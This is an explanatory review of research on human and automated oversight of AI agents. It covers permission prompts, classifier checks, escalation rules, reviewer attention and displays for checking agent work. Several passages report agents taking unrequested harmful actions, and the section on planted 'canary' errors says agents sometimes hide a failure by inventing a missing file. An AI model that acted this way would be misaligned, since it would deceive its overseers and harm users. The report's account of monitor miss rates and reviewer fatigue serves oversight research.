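In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim them, a fifth approve by default, and a third have become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones may be worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Still, 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, so their attention depends partly on the stakes.

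Many people turn off an agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 file incidents, and weak review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of those 80, the agent did ask, but the prompt told the user too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The collection includes only reported problems, so it can't show how many incidents prompts prevented.

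According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, so a user who reads every prompt may still not learn which files a command will change.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most of its subscribers. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews what the agent is about to do and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Before making the change, Anthropic compared this automated check with human review.

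The study's 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research firm, did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured.

They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Early in a session, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to fill in this table:

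| | Check blocked it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A company that used human approval to back up the check under these conditions could therefore expect people to catch about one in 20 of the dangerous commands that the check missed.

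Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval wouldn't have harmed them, and some may have assumed that the test environment was safe. A developer whose own files are at risk might check more carefully. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was equally artificial throughout a session. Part of the fall could still have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

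The 89% figure also needs some caution, because the commands in the study were obviously dangerous and subtler ones may be harder to catch. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic test in which the check missed 17% of 52 "overeager" actions by agents. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the software developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's broader security claims.

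Records of real work suggest the same conclusion as the experiment. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

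Despite the 13.6% detection rate, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Someone who knows that a change could bring down a service has more reason to read it than someone clicking through their fiftieth prompt. Automated review can help by reducing the number of approval requests. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its own check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that only about 7% of chats with the check switched on are interrupted.

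### Prompts that people can read

In another experiment, people refused much more often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the day's tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven on average and approved 94% of the necessary ones.

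Several things could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions went too far, so people weren't looking for something rare. The two studies also asked for different judgements, and an unrequested action isn't always unwelcome. For example, 88% of these participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had told it to.

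Letting people set rules in advance did not improve on this. Another 35 participants wrote one rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. In 114 of the 140 rules, they told the assistant to ask each time. When it asked about actions that went too far, they approved two-thirds of them. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of all such actions.

### Errors that pass the tests

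A permission prompt lets people stop a harmful command, but it doesn't show them whether the finished program gives wrong answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice these silent errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills completed six small tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed the supplied tests in another, and passed the tests but was wrong in the third. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

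In one task, the agent wrote code to calculate a running total of a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

People fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. They nearly always checked something, but many of the checks could not have found the error:

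| How far people got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed two more errors without a targeted check.)

The biggest drop came from people who checked without a particular risk in mind, such as by rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own code. People who produced evidence of the error usually recognised the error, but in five cases they misread the evidence.

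People were often sure of code that was wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the error (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had dealt with the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on those where they hadn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

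A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of the 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people. Over the whole experiment, people fixed about the same share of silent errors before a visible failure as after one, so the effect needs a larger test.

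Learning about their own mistakes seems to have helped participants more. After the first round, they saw whether each of their three programs really worked. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent errors, up from 28%. They were no more likely to check than before, but they recognised more of the errors. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

The 39% figure would change with a different set of errors, since success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Participants may also have tried less hard than they would at work. One said the tasks felt low stakes and didn't seem to deserve more effort.

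### Developers' shortcuts

Professionals who supervise agents every day save effort too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it and reviewed what it produced, but they rarely watched it work.

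They found the final review difficult because they hadn't written the code. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to read everything again, since it might have changed other parts as well. To cope, they used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
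- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working in an area they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent does. But code can pass weak tests and still be wrong, and passing tests reassured many people in the Python experiment when they shouldn't have. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area is even riskier, because the developer has little chance of noticing its mistakes. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code looked "legit".

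The developers used shortcuts only for some work. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly what the code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and reading every line will be less practical for people who now delegate work that takes an agent hours.

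### Which kinds of review held up

People oversaw agents worst when they approved raw commands one at a time, especially late in a session. Unfocused checks of finished code worked little better. In the Python experiment they led to one repair in 24 cases, whereas people who tested a risk specific to the task fixed 26 errors in 40. Better programmers may be more likely to run such tests, so telling everyone to run them might not produce as large a gain.

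People at least pay attention when they review a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. This doesn't show that they are better at finding errors in plans, since most permission requests are probably harmless and a person may reject a sound plan because they prefer another. The difference does fit how people divide the work with the agent. Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, so a plan covers the part they have opinions on. But none of these studies counted the flawed plans that people approved, and the code can still fail to handle refunds when the plan mentions them.

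Watching an agent and interrupting it is the hardest method to judge, because nobody has measured what share of the agent's errors users catch that way. Experienced users do more of it, but that share probably depends on how well they know the subject. In the same Anthropic data, people whom a model rated as experts in their task succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, more than twice as often as those it rated as novices. Part of this difference may come from how the model rated people, because it partly considered whether they corrected the agent. Passing tests are also the kind of evidence that misled people in the Python experiment.

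All the measured detection rates come from small pieces of work, either a single action or a function that took people about ten minutes. An agent that has worked for 45 minutes may have changed dozens of files, and the reviewer has to work out which of many possible mistakes to test for.

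## How should a system choose which cases to hand to a person?

Reviewers who can't check everything an AI system does can still prevent many of its errors if they see the right cases. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a person. Some agents already escalate when they stop to ask for clarification, but most research covers simpler work, in which the system gives one answer per case.

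### Fixed rules and confidence thresholds

The simplest method is a fixed rule based on the type of action. An online shop can send every refund above $200 to a manager, and a company can require approval before an agent deletes data. Anyone can read such a rule and predict its effect, and it works even if the system cannot detect its own errors. But it treats all cases of one type alike. The shop's manager has to review a $250 refund that is obviously valid, while a suspicious claim for $150 is approved without review.

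A system can use a confidence threshold to decide case by case. It scores how likely each of its answers is to be right, and a person gets the cases that score below a cut-off. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) reports that large online platforms moderate content in roughly this way, with an algorithm handling the obvious violations and human moderators screening the rest.

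The standard way to set the cut-off comes from work by C. K. Chow in 1970. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a handover as a loss of *c*, answering has an expected loss of 1 − *q*, where *q* is the system's chance of being right. The system should therefore answer only if *q* is at least 1 − *c*. If an error costs $200 and a handover costs $10, *c* is 0.05 and the cut-off is 95%.

Chow's rule assumes that the confidence score is accurate. It also assumes that every handover incurs the same loss, which would be true only if the person did equally well on every case.

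### People have to do better on the cases they get

Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and the 100 cases with the lowest confidence contain 30 of them. If reviewers decide those 100 cases, the number of errors depends on how often they are right:

| Reviewers' accuracy on the 100 cases | Errors in the 100 | Errors in the other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
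| 70% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 85% | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The system was right on 70% of these cases, so reviewers who are also right on 70% would not improve overall accuracy, and less accurate reviewers would lower it. Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on these, because cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for people.

The choice of cases matters as much as the reviewers' skill. If the system handed over 100 cases at random, about five would contain its errors. Reviewers with 85% accuracy would replace those five errors with 15 of their own, raising the total number of errors to 60.

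### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which means training a system to take the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. In the paper's example, a model that looks for melanoma is often wrong about the unpigmented kind, so a confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should keep them.

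Some invented figures show how much this can matter:

| Kind of mole | Model is right | Doctor is right | Who decides with an 80% threshold | Who decides with learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90% | Model | Model |
| Unpigmented | 70% | 60% | Doctor | Model |
| Recently changed | 85% | 92% | Model | Doctor |

If the three kinds are equally common, the model alone is right 83% of the time. The threshold lowers this to 80% because it sends the doctor only the cases the doctor is worst at. Learning to defer raises it to 86%. The doctor does better on moles that have changed because the patient can describe the change, while the model has only the picture.

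Mozannar and Sontag write the objective for two functions that the system learns together. One, *h*, gives an answer *h*(*x*) for each case *x*. The other, *r*, decides who answers, with *r*(*x*) = 1 if the person does and 0 if the model does. If *y* is the right answer and *m* is the person's, training tries to minimise the average of

(1 − *r*(*x*)) × **1**[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × **1**[*m* ≠ *y*]

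where **1**[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, the objective counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over. The best possible rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the second term is a constant, so that every handover costs the same, the objective becomes the one behind Chow's rule.

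A person's time also costs something. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a consultation fee to each expert's expected errors and sends the case wherever the total is lowest. If the fee is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the doctor's seven-point advantage on changed moles is too small to justify a consultation.

Training the model and the handover rule together can also produce a more useful model. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which a simple model can separate two classes only with a straight line, but the cases fall into two groups that no single line can handle. An expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone would draw a compromise line that probably suits neither group, whereas one trained to work with the expert can specialise in the smaller group and hand over the rest. A company that rents a finished model can't retrain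 it this way, but it can still learn the handover rule separately. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) analyses this case for several experts.

The practical obstacle is that the system needs examples of people's decisions, along with the right answers, for both the kinds of case it might keep and the kinds it might hand over. Madras and colleagues found such records hard to get and tested their method on simulated decision-makers. They suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes, but a rule built on pooled data may still work badly for a particular doctor.

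### Two thresholds

Besides answering or handing a case to a person, some systems can discard their own work and try again. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that have one check that takes little effort, such as an automatic score, and another that takes much more, such as inspection by a person. The best policy uses two thresholds to accept results with a high score, reject those with a low score, and send those in between to the more demanding check.

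Suppose the expensive check costs $10, accepting a wrong result costs $100 and rejecting a sound one costs $40. If a result scores 60%, accepting it costs $40 on average and rejecting it costs $24, so checking is cheapest. Accepting is cheaper than checking when the score is above 90%, and rejecting is cheaper than checking when it is below 25%.

This calculation requires the score to be calibrated, meaning that results with a score of 60% are right 60% of the time. The score also has to be sharp, meaning that it is often close to 0 or 100%. If a system is right 95% of the time and gives every result a score of 95%, the score is calibrated but can't help choose between cases.

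Kiyani and colleagues also built an algorithm that doesn't need a calibrated score. It adjusts both thresholds as the results of thorough checks come in, to keep wrong acceptances and wrong rejections below chosen limits. It also sends a small random share of the clear-cut cases for the thorough check, because otherwise nobody would find out if the quick check started accepting bad results.

In a test on small sudoku puzzles, a language model proposed one digit at a time. With a thorough check of every digit, it solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 checks per puzzle. The two-threshold policy solved 43.1% with 2.87 thorough checks, and the quick check alone solved 33.6%. The policy saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where checking is most needed, because the quick check's scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with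 2.8 checks. The framework assumes the thorough check is always right, but human reviewers of complex work make mistakes.

Selective human review can also lower the cost of audits that test whether the overall share of faulty results is above some limit. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that combining AI scores with selected human checks cost up to 39% less than using only the cheaper of the two. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive.

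### One reader or two

A large trial in Sweden tested escalation in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. If the program failed to produce a score, the examination got the usual two readers.

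*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

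| | AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result still met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse.

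The score worked because it concentrated the cancers in a small group. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, found 72 cancers per 1,000 examinations among those with two readers and one per 1,000 among the rest. Among examinations scored 1 to 7, radiologists had to read about 5,000 to find one cancer.

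The program ranked examinations by risk, not by how uncertain its predictions were. An examination near the top of the scale may have a fairly certain prediction of cancer. The second reader still reviews these examinations because they are where a missed cancer is most likely.

At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so it doesn't show that a program can clear mammograms by itself. The reduced reading can't explain the extra cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists in that group also saw the risk scores and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas, and the trial tested all of this together. They still used their own judgement, and called back only 39% of the women whose examinations the program ranked in roughly the top 1% for risk. Most of them had more than five years' experience, and nobody with less than two years could read alone. Lång and colleagues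 warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the program once they believe it is safe.

### How much review does an agent need?

An organisation that wants to use an agent may start from a required level of reliability and ask how many cases people would have to review to reach it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a method for answering this, called READY. For a simple confidence threshold, it uses this formula:

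reliability = (share kept × accuracy on those cases) + (share handed over × people's accuracy on those cases)

With the 85% accurate reviewers from the earlier example, this gives an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 97.8% + 0.1 × 85% = 96.5%, or 35 errors in 1,000 cases.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a cut-off for each agent, aiming five points above the target to be safe, and the other half to test it. An agent passed only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability with human review reached the target. For a target of 76%, four of the agents did as follows:

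| Agent | Right without review | Cases sent to a person | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence predicts its errors less well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4's about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A company that picks an agent by accuracy alone could therefore pay for much more human work.

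The exact percentages depend partly on which cut-offs an agent's confidence values allow. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different values, so only full review met the target. Two other agents were equally accurate, but the one whose confidence values ranked cases better needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest usable cut-off overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

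A larger caveat is that nobody reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that people would get 90% of them right, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. At a target of 85%, every agent had to hand over more than 90% of its cases, partly because the five-point margin raised the effective target to that 90% limit.

### Confident errors

In the example of 1,000 cases, even perfect reviewers leave 20 errors, because they never see the cases where the system was confident but wrong. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* suggests how common such cases can be. Of 305 interval cancers, 23 had the lowest possible risk score at the earlier screening, and 183 scored below 10. Under the Swedish rule, those 183 women would have had only one reader. Some of their cancers may not have been visible yet, and a second reader wouldn't have helped with those.

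Agents that decide for themselves when to ask for help have the same weakness, because an agent that overlooks evidence of an error has no reason to ask. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

Random checks of accepted cases can reveal that confident errors exist, but find few of them. If reviewers check 2% of the 900 accepted cases, they read 18 per batch and find an error in fewer than half of the batches. Several months of these checks are enough to estimate the error rate. To stop a particular serious error, the organisation needs a fixed rule that sends every case in that category to a person, whatever its score.

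### Unfamiliar cases

A confidence score that was accurate on last year's cases may be wrong on a new kind of case. The Swedish trial had a safe default for examinations the program couldn't score, but such a default only works when the failure is visible. A program may instead give an ordinary-looking score to an image unlike any in its training data.

A limit on average error can hide failures on a new kind of case. If a policy accepts no more than 5% of all wrong results, and a new kind of case accounts for 4% of them, the policy could accept every wrong result of the new kind and still meet its limit. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only on average, because their policy uses only the case's score. A fixed rule can also help, such as sending a person the first 50 cases from any new customer or product line. Chatrath and colleagues would also repeat the whole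 test whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially.

### Too many cases for the reviewers

A fixed cut-off sends more cases to reviewers on busy days and after a change that makes the system less certain. If the reviewers hurry, the extra cases can cancel the benefit of review. Suppose that in the earlier example reviewers are right 85% of the time on 50 cases but only 70% of the time on 100. Sending all 100 leaves 50 errors, the same number as with no review. If the 50 least confident cases contain 18 of the errors, sending only those leaves about 40.

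An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can limit the share of cases it hands to them and adjust the cut-off to stay within that limit. It should rank cases by how much a person is likely to improve the result, weighted by the stakes. This ranking may differ from one based on the system's confidence.

### A queue of hard cases

Good escalation changes what reviewers see. Errors are no longer rare in their queue, which should make them more alert, but it also makes them quicker to suspect a sound result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' readings of 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with the original readings of the same images in ordinary screening:

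| | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half the images show cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half the images show cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Some of the change may have come from the study setting, where a false alarm doesn't send anyone for a biopsy. But the Swedish researchers counted on a milder version of the same effect. They showed radiologists the risk scores partly to get them to look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

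An organisation therefore can't use its reviewers' accuracy on ordinary work in a formula like READY's. It has to measure their accuracy on the escalated queue, including how often they reject sound results. Mixing the random checks of accepted cases into that queue without labelling them might also help reviewers remember what an ordinary case looks like.

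## How can review be made to work on tasks that are hard to check?

A good escalation rule sends reviewers the cases that most need a person, and these are often the hardest to check. An organisation can try to make reviewers more attentive, show them better information, rearrange the work, or give part of the checking to software. Many of the methods for making reviewers more attentive were tested on people judging single answers, so it is less clear how well they work for someone supervising an agent.

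### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who sees an AI system's answer first may never form a view of their own. Designers can add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

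In the first of three forcing designs, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
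|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion. They didn't raise accuracy overall, because people also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw explanations. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The three designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

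Buçinca and colleagues report that people disliked the designs that helped them most. They base this on a correlation in which people who liked or trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. On average, people found the forcing designs more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them than the designs with explanations.

The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Those three designs worked worst for the people who least enjoy hard thinking.

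Answering before seeing an agent's work would often mean doing the whole task. A programmer can't migrate 60 files just to judge the agent's migration, but could question the agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, a second had to imagine what would happen if its most important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

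People prompted to identify assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people prompted to imagine changes, but neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of a correct judgement. They recommend prompts about assumptions, but their results don't show that these are better than no prompt.

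### Planted errors

To keep baggage screeners alert when real weapons are extremely rare, many airports use X-ray machines that occasionally add a stored image of a prohibited item to the picture of a real bag. If the screener misses it, a message appears on the screen. Screeners see more targets and get regular feedback this way, and the airport learns how often they miss one.

A bank could plant errors in draft loan decisions to measure how many its officers catch. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 drafts, ten of which are wrong, and the bank adds 40 with planted errors. The share of wrong drafts rises from 1% to almost 5%. If she catches 20 of the 40, the bank estimates her detection rate at 50%, with a standard error of about eight percentage points. The bank would need several such batches to compare her fairly with a colleague.

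The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. If the bank plants only arithmetic mistakes, the officer may get better at finding those and still miss that a restaurant counted the sale of its ovens as income. Someone must also make sure that no planted error reaches a customer. It is also hard to show that planting errors helps officers detect real ones, because so few real ones turn up.

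Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. They also suggest testing the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted. An honest agent would report that it can't find the file, but agents sometimes conceal a failure by inventing the file or substituting another source.

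### How much of the evidence comes from agents?

Canaries are one item in a long list of remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose for the supervision of agents. Theirs is a position paper, and they don't test the remedies themselves. The closest evidence for some of them is:

| Proposal | Closest evidence | Did people supervise an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the AI's | The meal experiment | No, they judged single answers |
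| Question the assumptions behind a plan | The writing experiment | No, the plans and drafts were fixed |
| Plant errors | Airport screening, and Anthropic's test with one dangerous command | Yes in Anthropic's test, but only to measure detection |
| Run automatic checks before human review | The same Anthropic test | Yes |
| Give reviewers breaks and rotate them between tasks | The fall in refusals during Anthropic's sessions | Yes, but a decline over time doesn't show that a break reverses it |

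Rotation could mean moving people between different tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. It has a drawback on long tasks, since a reviewer who takes over halfway through a migration has to find out what the agent has already done.

Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to drop targets that reward speed, and to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work is approved. Cigna did the opposite with monthly scorecards that showed doctors how fast they cleared claims. Employers could monitor reviewers for signs of fatigue, such as spending less time on each case while approving just as many. But this is workplace surveillance, and people can learn to produce good figures without reviewing any better.

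### What the reviewer sees

Even an attentive reviewer can miss an error in a long record of an agent's actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft, reports three studies with 12 people in each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots.

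In the first study, people ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none worked out the right answer.

In the second study, people judged the answers to tasks that the agent had already finished, using three kinds of summary:

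| Summary | Wrong answers that people caught | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| A short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. But the reasons people gave support the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process without the details of each step.

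For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Finding those errors took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one, though with so few people this difference could be chance.

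When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements raised their confidence. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. A safer design would tick only requirements that something other than the agent has checked.

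The display also couldn't show what the agent had failed to look for. One participant could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the search was complete.

### Reviewers who can't see their effect

A better display may not help if reviewers think their work makes no difference. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI assistant and 159 statistics students. After two months, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which kinds of conversation to review, share interesting ones with each other, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

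Choosing conversations made the work less monotonous, and sharing them gave the tutors a sense of community. But they doubted that their corrections mattered, because they rarely saw the assistant change. They also lacked an agreed standard, and one tutor objected to something in one chat and then to its opposite in another. A better interface can't settle what the assistant is supposed to do, so whoever runs the course has to decide that and show the tutors what their feedback changed. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, so it is unknown whether more satisfying work would have made them better reviewers.

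Trying to check everything can also be discouraging. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many people checked every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or focusing on borderline grades.

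### Making the work easier to check

Some remedies change how the agent works so that the reviewer's job is easier. The case for them rests more on reasoning than on controlled trials.

Splitting a code migration into batches gives the reviewer less to search at a time, but an edit in one batch can break a file in another. Someone therefore has to test the whole program after each batch, as well as read the changes.

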